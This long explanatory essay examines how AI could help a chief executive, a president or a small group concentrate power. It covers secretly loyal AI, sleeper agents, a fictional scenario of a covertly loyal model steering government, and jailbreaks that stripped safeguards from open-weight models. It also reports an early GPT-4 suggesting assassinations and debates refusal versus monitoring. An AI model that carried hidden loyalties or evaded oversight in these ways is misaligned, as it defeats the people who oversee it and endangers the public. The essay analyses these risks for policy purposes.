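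These events make it seem somewhat harder for a company to seize power and somewhat easier for a head of state. The government took a leading company's best models off the market within days, and that company's next competitor then complied with a request. But both interventions concerned the use of models outside the company that made them. If a company keeps a model for itself, there is no release date, so the 30-day period never begins.

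### Would a lead last?

Thirty days of early access is a modest advantage at the pace of AI progress in recent years. If progress were nine times faster, those 30 days would equal about nine months at the recent pace. The value of any lead therefore depends on how far AI has taken over AI research.

Google used AI to write more than a quarter of its new code in 2024, according to Stix and colleagues, and in March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. But coding is only part of AI research, because people also have to choose which ideas to test and interpret the results.

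How much AI speeds up research depends heavily on the share of the work it leads. Suppose the work that AI leads takes no time and people do the rest as slowly as before. If AI led a quarter of the work, the whole project would run at 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.33 times its old speed. A company that had handed half of its research to AI would only have doubled its speed, which is far short of Davidson's scenario. To reach nine times the old speed, AI would have to lead about 89% of the work. Most of the gain would come when AI already led most of the work, since going from 80% to 90% would raise the speed from five times the old one to ten. The calculation leaves out the time that experiments take to run and treats all work as equally easy to hand over.

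Coming up with new ideas may be harder to automate than coding. If so, a company that dismissed its researchers could not expect to keep making discoveries at the same rate. As long as the company needs researchers, they can see what it is building, and some can leave for a competitor.

Faster research would not necessarily lengthen the leader's head start. If its competitors automated research at the same rate, they would stay the same number of months behind, but each month would represent a bigger difference in ability. A company three months ahead might then have a short period in which nobody else could match its systems or even examine them properly.

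### Why an insider might want secret loyalty

Unlike a president, the head of an AI company cannot openly demand that the army's machines obey him, because no government would knowingly buy weapons or office software that obeyed the supplier's boss. He would need the AI to have a secret loyalty, meaning that it appears to serve everyone but covertly serves one person or group.

Davidson and colleagues compare a secretly loyal AI to a spy who does the job well for years while waiting for a chance to help someone else. Such a system would understand what its real master wanted and pursue it flexibly as circumstances changed, which a program with one hidden fault could not do. If the company's AI helped to build later models, the loyalty could spread to systems that a government or army bought years afterwards. An executive would then have influence where he had no authority, and he could keep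 it even after losing his job.

No one is known to have built anything like this. Davidson told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that models were not yet clever enough to carry out such a strategy. Anthropic researchers had trained "sleeper agents", models with bad behaviour that stayed hidden under ordinary conditions, but he called these only a loose analogue. He thought extensive testing would probably expose a hidden agenda. He and his colleagues add that building such a model would have taken a lot of technical work, which other employees would be likely to notice.

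Davidson argues that secret loyalties are technically more plausible than scheming, in which an AI develops hidden aims of its own by accident. If hidden aims can arise when nobody wants them, a skilled group should find it easier to produce them deliberately. This is a fair point about feasibility, but it does not make secret loyalty more likely, because a secret loyalty, unlike scheming, needs a person with the right access who decides to commit something close to treason.

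It also depends on the company being far ahead, because then its own experts might be the only ones able to check its work. If competitors had comparable AI, they could help a government examine the systems it buys, and outside audits would be more likely to find something wrong.

### A chief executive takes power

In the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, Kastner (2025) shows how these advantages might combine. The story begins in July 2027 at a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI already does most of its research. The chief executive wants a good future for humanity but likes being in control, and he expects the government to take over soon. In August, he uses his private access to a model that refuses nothing to make the company's next AI secretly loyal to him, so he doesn't need an engineer's help.

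Later that year the president sets up a committee to oversee the company, and the chief executive loses his special powers. This makes no difference, because the AI that advises the committee is working for him. In 2028 the government closes the competing American projects and gives OpenBrain their computers. It does so on the same AI's advice, and the stated reason is competition with China. The rival executives suspect him and demand to inspect the AI, but it is so far ahead of their own systems that they find nothing.

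The AI spreads through the economy and the armed forces while quietly improving the reputation of the man it obeys, and one of his allies wins the presidency. Without ever staging a coup, he ends up like a Japanese shogun, making the real decisions while the president and Congress keep their titles.

AI Futures Project members' guesses at the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%, assuming AI takeover does not happen first. They think the chance is higher if small groups are included. The estimates cover every way a chief executive might do it, not just this story. Kastner calls the story one of a few that seem to him about equally likely.

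Kastner makes four assumptions: the company can give its AI the goals it wants, nobody can reliably check what goals an AI has, one company in one country has a commanding lead, and its chief executive is hungry for power. Kastner admits that the first two are in some tension, because people who cannot inspect an AI's goals will struggle to know whether they have instilled the right ones. The chief executive has the same problem, since an AI that was using him and planned to discard him later would look just like a loyal one. Kastner hopes this will deter real executives.

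No company had a commanding lead in 2026 either, when three were competing at the top. In the scenario, OpenBrain is only three to six months ahead when it moves against its rivals, but AI is doing the research by then, so a lead of that length matters far more than it would have in 2026. The scenario would probably fail if a close competitor could examine OpenBrain's AI, or if the government had started watching the company's internal work a year earlier. Kastner thinks a sufficiently concerned government could prevent secret loyalties, and could do so considerably more easily than it could prevent AI from developing bad goals of its own.

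One LessWrong reader doubted that quiet influence could achieve so much. He guessed, with little confidence, that measures such as adjusting social media feeds would make a chief executive at most ten times more likely to become dictator. He thought the chance without secret loyalty was very small, so he still expected the attempt to fail. His objection applies mainly to the political half of Kastner's story. The chief executive in the story also secretly controls some of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons, though he never needs to use them.

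The fear that AI could let one person become a dictator predates AI capable of making that possible. In emails made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that the company's goals included avoiding an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI is AI about as capable as people at most tasks). He warned against a structure that would let one person become a dictator if they chose to.

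## Can power become entrenched without a coup?

The chief executive in Kastner's story never needs a coup, but he has a plan from the start. Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, thinks a tiny group could also end up in charge through changes that nobody fully planned. She wrote 80,000 Hours' profile of the problem. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi on the organisation's podcast, she described a country that still has elections and courts, but where they do little to restrain the people who control the AI.

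Hadshar worries that leaders may use AI to take more power, that the economy may stop needing most people's work, and that the public may lose track of what is going on. According to 80,000 Hours, experts disagree about which of these matters most. Hadshar is more worried when powerful people deliberately drive these changes, and she expects them to. But if the slower routes are realistic, the case for ranking power concentration above misuse does not depend on anyone attempting a coup.

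### An elected leader with obedient officials

In an executive coup, an elected leader removes the checks on their own power until the old legal order is gone. This can take years, and the leader may have a legal argument for every step. The leader needs officials to cooperate, unless AI can do their work.

In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak imagines a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter", in which AI systems do the work of the US tax authority. A president could order them to go after his opponents without having to worry, as he would with human inspectors, that one of them would leak the order, report it or resign.

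An order is much more likely to leak when many people know about it. Suppose a campaign of politically motivated audits takes 500 inspectors, and each has an independent 1% chance of telling a journalist. The chance that all 500 keep quiet is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If AI does the audits and only five people know about the order, the chance that they all keep quiet is about 95%. Real officials influence one another, so these figures are only a rough guide.

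AI could also help the president decide whom to audit. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, notes that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Most of these records reveal little individually, but AI can combine them into a full picture of the life of everyone in the country. A government with such files could identify the organisers of a protest, find a minor law that each of them had broken, and prosecute only them. The charges might well stand up in court, because the organisers would have broken the law.

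Censorship could be just as hard to spot. For Stead and Hobbs, the tools for controlling what a population believes include the algorithms that choose what people see. A government that controlled those algorithms could show critical posts to fewer people without banning any posts.

Amodei's example is about what American law allowed in 2026. He says national security agencies were already using Claude extensively, including for intelligence analysis, but he does not accuse any of them of building such files on Americans.

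Existing checks may be too slow to stop a government that builds AI systems that can identify anonymous people or make important decisions about huge numbers of citizens. Barak points out that lawmakers did not have such systems in mind when they wrote the rules that restrain governments. Legislatures and courts have also been much slower than the executive to adopt AI.

He thinks AI could also be an excellent watchdog. Officials can hide wrongdoing from a human investigator among huge numbers of documents, but an AI monitor could read them all. Its operators could then erase its memory, so a government might show it secrets that the government would never show a human inspector. The courts, legislators and journalists who check the government would need strong AI of their own, and a leader who wanted to avoid scrutiny would have a strong reason to keep it from them.

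### A government that doesn't need its taxpayers

Democratic governments are supposed to serve their citizens, and they also have a financial reason to. 80,000 Hours points out that healthy, contented people work more productively, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. Much of that reason would disappear if AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax. Hadshar compares this to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments that rely on oil money to neglect or repress their people. The AI version is called the "intelligence curse".

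Suppose a fifth of a country's workers stop paying tax in protest. If workers provide 80% of the government's revenue, the government loses 16% of its revenue and would probably have to negotiate. If they provide only 20%, it loses 4% and can probably wait for the protest to end. In the second case, AI companies provide most of the rest, so ministers would worry far more about a threat from the largest of them than about the protest.

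Most oil states own their oil, but private companies own the leading AI systems. A government that relied on taxes from these companies might end up serving them, and 80,000 Hours expects something like this if the link between governments and their citizens breaks.

Workers would also lose the power to strike. Hadshar told Qureshi that labour is valuable and that nobody can seize it. A government can lock people up, but it can't use their skills without their cooperation. If AI could do every job, nobody would need those skills.

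Meanwhile, the rich could do more with their money. A billionaire with a huge project now has to find skilled people who are willing to work on it, and Amazon takes 1.5 million people to run. Large organisations also become inefficient beyond a certain size. With AI, the billionaire could buy more AI workers almost at once, as long as there were enough chips to run them. Hadshar expects people to turn wealth into power, and power into wealth, much faster than they do now.

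In an extreme case, one country might outgrow all the others combined. No country currently earns more than about a quarter of the world's income. If a country with a quarter grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would have just over half after five years and about 99% after 25. 80,000 Hours thinks this is possible but sees many complications. For example, the country would have to keep its lead in AI throughout, while everyone else tried to catch up.

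Employees' pay and benefits have been a falling share of American national income for decades, down from well over half around 1970. The intelligence curse might look like this at the beginning, but the fall started long before companies had AI that could replace many workers, so most of it must have other causes. Employees also still earn about half of all income, so the country is a long way from living off its AI companies. Hadshar said in late 2025 that she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme power concentration if AI never improved beyond its level at the time.

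Oil has not corrupted every country that found it. Norway was already a stable democracy when drillers struck oil in its North Sea waters in 1969, and it has remained one. Its government taxed the oil heavily and saved much of the money in a public fund. If democratic institutions exist before the money arrives, voters can help decide who gets it. Today's established democracies would already have those institutions when AI revenue arrived.

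Norway's example is only partly reassuring, because oil made the state rich without putting most Norwegians out of work. They could still strike, and their taxes still mattered. AI might make a state rich while putting most of its citizens out of work. Norway's experience is therefore a better argument for deciding how to tax and share the income from AI while most citizens still have jobs and can strike than for expecting the problem to solve itself.

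### A public that cannot keep up

People could organise to keep their power if they saw they were losing it, but Hadshar fears that they might not notice. Change could become so fast that only those with the best AI and the most computing power could follow it. Companies and governments would also have reasons to hide what their AI systems can do. Some reasons would be legitimate, because it may be hard to describe a system's abilities without revealing sensitive information.

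Citizens would then depend on AI advisers to tell them which news mattered. An adviser might favour the company that built it, either because the company trained it to or because nobody had thought about how its training could skew its advice.

Qureshi couldn't see why people wouldn't be sceptical of what an AI told them about the powerful. Hadshar replied that people believe plenty of things they read on the internet, because they have formed habits about what to trust there. She also thinks the amount of new information may leave them no choice but to rely on AI. People might stop using an extremely biased AI adviser, so she is more worried about a bias too mild to drive them away. She suggests paying particular attention to how journalists and the Supreme Court will get their information, because they may be more important checks on power than the public as a whole.

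This is the least studied of Hadshar's three worries. Nobody knows how good AI will become at persuasion, and people may already be fairly good at resisting it. 80,000 Hours doubts that confusion alone would lead to extreme power concentration. Confusion would mostly help people who were already gaining power in other ways.

### An election that decides little

A fictional scenario in the 80,000 Hours profile shows how the three changes could reinforce one another. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates its research. The US government, afraid that China will overtake it, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and unemployment is rising.

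The president then proposes to block a merger between Apex and a rival that would give the combined company 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models predict a collapse if he blocks it. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers, most of which come from one of the merging companies, hear that the merger is good for the country, and the proposal is quietly dropped.

Hadshar described to Qureshi what an election might be like in such a country. The parties use AI from the big companies to help choose their candidates, so the candidates tend to approve of what those companies are doing. Nobody has a job, and the candidates compete to offer the most generous benefits. The winner pays them and the voters are content. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide the country's foreign policy, what it invests in and much of what people believe.

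The president in the story is weak partly because the budget depends on companies like Apex, and partly because voters hear only one side. If he gives in, Apex gains more money and more influence over what people hear, and the next president will find it even harder to refuse. But a lot has to go wrong at once for this to happen. The president might have refused if a company outside the merger had supplied a second economic forecast, or if voters had used advisers from several competing companies. 80,000 Hours itself calls the scenario very stylised.

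Barak doubts that voters would accept a "permanent underclass" for long while they still had a working democracy. He says that few politicians in either American party are committed to completely free markets, and that hostility to AI is one of the few things Republican and Democratic voters share. If AI caused hardship for most voters, the government would have to respond.

This is a good reason to think that a democracy would not leave most of its people poor. But the voters in Hadshar's election have won generous benefits and still have no say over foreign policy or the companies that pay for those benefits. Barak himself says that a future under a small unelected group would be bad even if everyone were materially well off. His argument also assumes that democracy survives, and he thinks there is a very real danger that it won't.

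### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from the US government, and Stead and Hobbs call the dispute that followed a "warning shot". The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, was already using Claude widely, including on classified networks. Anthropic wanted its contracts to rule out mass surveillance in the United States and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement.

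Amodei objected to the surveillance on principle. He objected to the weapons mainly because AI was not yet reliable enough, and he accepted that they might one day be critical to national defence. The department insisted on "any lawful use". According to Amodei, it threatened to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never before applied to an American company. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove the safeguards. He called the threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

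The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that the military wanted to do either of the things Anthropic feared. He said in a statement quoted by the German broadcaster DW that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the military had no interest in it. He objected to giving a supplier a veto, saying in remarks carried by the news site Common Dreams that the Pentagon would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions.

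Amodei and Parnell may have meant different things by surveillance. Amodei says the government can legally buy people's location records and analyse them with AI. If so, a contract for "any lawful use" permits this, and Parnell's assurance about illegal surveillance would not rule it out.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth carried out the first threat in March by designating Anthropic a risk under two laws. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and President Trump banned its products across the government, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts.

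In late August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of the designations and blocked both bans. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in violation of the First Amendment and had penalised it without due process, according to MLex's *Trump administration actions against Anthropic 'illegal and baseless,' US judge rules* (2026).

On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation abroad, which left the department unsure that Claude would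 work when needed. Katsas saw no retaliation, because in his view the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on regulating AI.

Both rulings can stand because the two laws define the risk differently. The law in the California case covers only adversaries who might deliberately sabotage or infiltrate government systems, while the law in the Washington case requires no bad motive, as 杨 explains in *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*. This difference does not settle whether the government was punishing Anthropic for its views, and the two courts reached different conclusions on that question about closely related measures.

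On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, a technology trade association, also calls the decision troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), and says the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

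The full D.C. Circuit has overturned panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse expects it to rehear Anthropic's case too (2026: *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court had not reheard the case when he wrote on November 20, so the Pentagon could still exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for the Pentagon.

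The dispute is weak evidence that a state can take control of a company's AI. The designation did not give the Pentagon a version of Claude without the safeguards, and it took away a product the Pentagon had used extensively. The case was also not about whether officials planned to spy on Americans.

It is better evidence of how far a company can restrain a government by refusing to cooperate. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. If a competitor accepts "any lawful use", the government can still get what it wanted, and other companies can see what refusing costs. The September ruling adds to the pressure because it treats a company's restrictions on its model as a reason to distrust the product, and by that reasoning a supplier that refuses nothing is the safer choice.

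Parnell's complaint still deserves an answer, because nobody elected Amodei and a company that can stop its model from working during a war has a great deal of power. Letting the government overrule such a company would help guard against a seizure of power by company insiders, but it would also make it harder for the company to refuse to help with an executive coup. Hadshar told Qureshi that many proposed remedies have this problem, because they restrain companies by strengthening the government, or the reverse. She did not think there was a robust answer about which to trust more.

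### Would everyone's interest in stopping it be enough?

The D.C. Circuit lists fifteen outside briefs supporting Anthropic in the Washington case and one supporting the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google.

Many critics of Hadshar's view would predict a broad alliance against anyone who tried to take that much power. Almost everyone would lose if a handful of people made all the important decisions, including most people who are powerful now, since a rival might end up in control instead of them. Hadshar accepts that this is the strongest objection to her view.

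Support from its allies did not win Anthropic the case, though judges are supposed to follow the law regardless of who supports each side. Hadshar gives several reasons why opposition to power concentration might also fail. Institutions may react too slowly. People may mistake a permanent change for ordinary corruption, or be too worried about a war or their jobs to pay attention. Some of the people best placed to resist may own shares that AI is making much more valuable, and may decide they are doing well enough not to.

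The history of dictatorship partly supports her view. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, according to 80,000 Hours, and most of them would presumably be better off with a say in who governs them. Their shared interest has not been enough to change this, partly because each person, like a soldier during a coup, is afraid of being the only one to resist. Established democracies rarely become dictatorships. Their citizens can oppose the government openly, so they can find out how many others agree with them.

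Hadshar thinks AI tools that help people coordinate might make the majority more powerful than it has ever been, although plotters could use the same tools. But even a perfectly organised majority needs something to bargain with. Most people in today's democracies have their work, their taxes and votes that still decide who governs. A gradual concentration of power would give them more time to use this leverage than a coup would, provided they noticed it before AI had replaced most of their work.

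## Why would safeguards stop terrorists but not the people who control the AI?

Soldiers, officials and workers can restrain a president who wants more power as long as he needs them. A terrorist who wants help from AI must instead get past the company that runs it, which doesn't want its product to kill anyone and can make an obedient AI refuse. But the people who decide what the AI refuses can also make it carry out all of their own requests.

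Ranking power concentration above misuse depends heavily on the claim that safeguards would stop terrorists but not the people who control the AI. If that claim is right, then as companies get better at controlling AI, the danger from terrorists shrinks while the danger from the controllers stays the same or grows.

### What a company can do about a terrorist

A company that rents out a model over the internet has several chances to stop an attacker. It can check who its customers are and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. It can run a classifier, a second AI system that reads the conversation and blocks anything dangerous. It can also ban customers who keep trying.

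Suppose the model refuses 90% of a terrorist's requests and a classifier catches 90% of the rest, so one request in a hundred gets through. If he makes 50 requests, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If the company bans him after three requests, the chance is about 3%. Real attackers learn from their failures and open new accounts, so the true figures would be higher. Still, watching for abuse can matter as much as training the model to refuse.

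These safeguards need not apply to the people who run the company, because unrestricted versions of a model exist inside it before the public sees the restricted one. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. When a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow down AI, the model suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named them. OpenAI never meant to release that version, but a chief executive with private access to a similar model would have no refusals to get around.

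Presidents and generals can be either users or controllers of AI. A government that rents AI from a company is only a user, and the company's rules can restrict it, as Claude's did at the Pentagon. It becomes a controller once it has its own version or takes over the company's project. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak expects significant pressure to give the military and intelligence agencies models that refuse less, because people doing sensitive work need to know exactly what a system will and will not do.

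### The bad principal problem

In economics and law, a principal is someone who gets another person, the agent, to act on their behalf. Guest and colleagues use the term for whoever an AI system is aligned with. The "bad principal problem" is that if the principal wants to do harm, better alignment helps them do it. Their main example is a totalitarian government that uses AI for mass surveillance. Alignment makes the AI more useful to such a government and less likely to cause an accident that hurts the government.

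If the person who wants to do harm is only a customer, better alignment makes the AI more likely to refuse him.

However, Guest and colleagues do not treat bad principals as the biggest worry. They list the problem last among four ways that alignment work could backfire. They say the order roughly follows how much harm they expect from each, though they made no rigorous attempt to rank them. They also think it is more important to keep malicious people away from other developers' models than to stop them from building their own. Anyone with a model's weights can make a copy that serves them instead of the developer. In 2023, researchers could largely remove a language model's safety training for a few hundred dollars on consumer-grade computers.

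A terrorist with a copy of the weights is therefore also a bad principal. He has the same freedom as the chief executive to use the AI as he likes, but far fewer computers to run it on.

### When anyone can download the model

The main weakness in the asymmetry is that companies publish the weights of some very good models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, classifiers and bans work only if the developer controls access to the model. Refusal training stays in the model, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily, and the developer can't recall copies of the weights.

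How much this matters depends on how good the open-weight models are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on an index of general ability. For each open-weight model, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when Moonshot published the weights in November. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind what insiders can use is probably longer.

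Other measures give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found an average of four months for general ability in the first part of 2026, according to its list of studies, *Open-weight models*. For cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July, AISI had estimated four to seven months using earlier models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen.

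All of these lags are under a year, and some of the models are already dangerous. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyberattacks without human help. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but the same techniques failed against Claude.

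Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this result, but others have found much the same. The nonprofit SaferAI gave Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could serve good or bad purposes. The model refused none, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. It is harder to measure how much the model's answers would help someone make a real weapon.

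Before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). A developer that removes a skill doesn't have to rely on the model refusing to use it. But the model was still very good at hacking. On three of AISI's simulated networks, it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model five months older (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

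By June the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were warning organisations to prepare. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can restrict powerful hacking abilities to friendly actors.

### Where the asymmetry still holds

The asymmetry between terrorists and the people who control the AI disappears for any ability that the best open-weight models have at a dangerous level. Suppose that in January closed models first become able to guide a novice through some kind of attack, and that open-weight models are six months behind. Good safeguards on the closed models will keep novices from getting this help until July. After that, an attacker can use an open-weight model, and the safeguards on the closed ones hardly matter.

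Barak accepts this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He sees refusals there as a way to "buy time" for better defences, such as early detection of new viruses and screening of DNA orders. That time can be valuable. Organisations that received Mythos Preview early used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But if defenders in the January example needed a year to prepare, they would be exposed for the remaining six months.

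Safeguards on closed models still matter for abilities that open-weight models have not reached. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. As long as the best developers keep their weights private, there will be a gap like this, and the people who control the closed models will have abilities that terrorists cannot get without defeating the safeguards or stealing the model. If AI speeds up AI research, a lag of a few months will mean a much bigger difference in ability, which will increase the controllers' advantage over terrorists.

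Someone who stole a leading model could avoid the lag altogether. The theft would probably take a government or a very capable criminal group, and neither would have much reason to share the model with lone killers. An insider would find it easier to steal. Davidson and colleagues, in *AI-Enabled Coups*, want companies to have security that works even against their own senior executives, because an unrestricted copy would be as useful to a plotter as to a terrorist.

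An attacker with the weights also needs computers to run them. Kimi K3, the model K3.1 Pro is based on, has 2.8 trillion weights. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 44 top gaming graphics cards. Most attackers would have to rent computers, and the owner might notice what they were doing. This protection doesn't last long either. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the leading models within a year.

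Barak argues that defence could win in many areas if more computing power makes AI more intelligent and well-meaning people have far more computing power than attackers do. He expects this in cybersecurity, where AI can find and fix the flaws that attackers need. He is less sure which side has the advantage in biology. Defence may well be harder there, since nobody can patch human bodies overnight as they can software.

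The lag affects plotters and terrorists differently. A terrorist needs a model good enough for his attack, and a company's better model matters to him only if someone uses it to stop him. A plotter who relies on exclusive access needs a better model than his opponents have. A three-month-old model might be enough for the terrorist but useless to the plotter, and it would help the plotter's opponents keep up with him. A short lag therefore weakens the case for ranking power concentration first, because it makes misuse easier and exclusive access less valuable. It does nothing to stop a president whose power comes from robots that obey him, because he doesn't need better AI than everyone else.

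### AI that refuses its own controllers

The asymmetry could also disappear if companies built AI that refused to help the companies themselves seize power. Anthropic says it is trying to do this. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which plays a large part in Claude's training, describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. It says that people who seized power illegitimately have historically needed many others to cooperate. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands" and to refuse, even if the request comes from Anthropic, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The blogger Doug Belshaw notes that Claude is supposed to act as a conscientious objector.

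Claude is supposed to judge whether a use of power is legitimate by considering how someone is gaining it, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check it, and whether the person is acting openly. Helping with the most extreme seizures of power is one of the few things Claude must never do, whatever the argument.

If this worked, it would turn one of the plotter's advantages against him. Every copy of an AI system has the same loyalties, which helps him if they are loyal to him. But if one copy refuses to take part in a coup, the others probably will too, whereas a general can look for another officer if one refuses.

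Anthropic wrote the rule and can change it. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says Anthropic doesn't address who controls changes or must approve them. He thinks it is far too early to make the document hard to amend, because it is at best a second draft and circumstances will change quickly. An essay in Lawfare argues that treating Claude as a good person hides the fact that power lies with the company that builds it, configures it and sells access to it. The constitution covers only the general-purpose Claude models, and Anthropic says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

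Another proposal is for developers to design AI agents that refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them. The legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue for this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their principals but have no respect for the law. Legislatures and courts would make the rules, so a company would have less influence over what its AI refused. Davidson and colleagues recommend something similar, and they also want AI systems that do AI research to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties.

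That extra rule matters because an action can be dangerous and still be legal. In one of their scenarios, a leading company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers want it to have ethical as well as legal limits, but the managers successfully argue that this would make it less productive. The system therefore follows any legal instruction, which could include making the next generation of AI secretly loyal to someone.

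Law-following AI might also do little against an executive coup, in which the leader has a legal argument for each step or changes the law first. Davidson and colleagues ask how much legal risk an AI should accept, and what it should do when the president and the courts disagree about what is legal. A plotter could use AI to help write justifications that other AI systems would accept. Rules strict enough to prevent all this might make the AI much less useful for ordinary work.

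Microsoft puts human control first. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants systems that are subordinate and controllable. He has announced a team to build them, and Microsoft AI calls its approach "humanist" because it aims to keep people in charge. An AI designed this way might, for example, always accept being shut down, and give up on a task it could only finish by working around its rules.

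The Microsoft approach is a sensible defence against AI that acts on its own, but it offers less protection against the people in charge. An AI that always gives way to an authorised person will resist a plot by that person only if other rules require it to and that person can't change them.

### Barak's case for oversight

Barak calls the constitution's section on concentrated power thoughtful and shares its intention, but he thinks relying on a model's character to prevent such concentration is "doomed to fail". He also wouldn't want AI to have the freedom this would require. He thinks civil liberties in the United States are better off because Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, revealed the agency's surveillance programmes, but he doesn't want an "AI Snowden" that leaks secrets. He says it would be deeply undemocratic for companies to design AI that could make that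 choice.

This is an argument against a bolder AI than the one Anthropic describes. Snowden took documents and gave them to journalists, but Anthropic asks Claude to decline to help and, for now, to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. An AI needs less independence to refuse an order than to leak a secret. Refusing is still a political act, though, if the AI works for an elected government and has misjudged the situation.

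The AI is likely to make misjudgements because it may know very little about what is going on. A human official can go home, read the news and talk to a neighbour, but Barak points out that an AI system on a classified network may see nothing except its task. Suppose a plotter asks one copy to list the officers who live near the capital, another to plan fuel deliveries for a weekend exercise and a third to draft a speech about restoring order. Each request could be innocent. The AI couldn't refuse all such requests without becoming useless to an honest general, but accepting them all would help the plotter.

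An AI monitor that could read all three requests would have a better chance of spotting the plot, and it could report to a court or a legislature instead of deciding by itself what to do. Barak therefore thinks oversight matters more than character. He thinks we have already lost if stopping a power grab requires heroism from the AI. He still wants AI to have good character, but he means the ordinary decency of someone who helps an elderly neighbour carry groceries.

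But the monitor helps only if someone acts on its reports. A president who has already weakened the courts can ignore the monitor's reports, and a chief executive may be able to switch it off. Refusal still has some value then, because a plotter whose AI won't help has to find another way to get the work done. Barak's argument is strongest against relying on refusal alone, and refusal can be combined with monitoring. A model could refuse the clearest cases, such as an order to arrest the legislature, while the monitor checked for plots that no single copy of the model could detect.

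### Is an AI that refuses its controllers still obedient?

An obedient AI can still refuse an order from someone who controls it, because controllers may disagree with one another or change their minds. Suppose a company's board decides in January that its AI must never help anyone, including the chief executive, insert a secret loyalty. In June the chief executive orders the AI to help him insert one, and it refuses. The AI is still obedient, because it is doing what the board intended.

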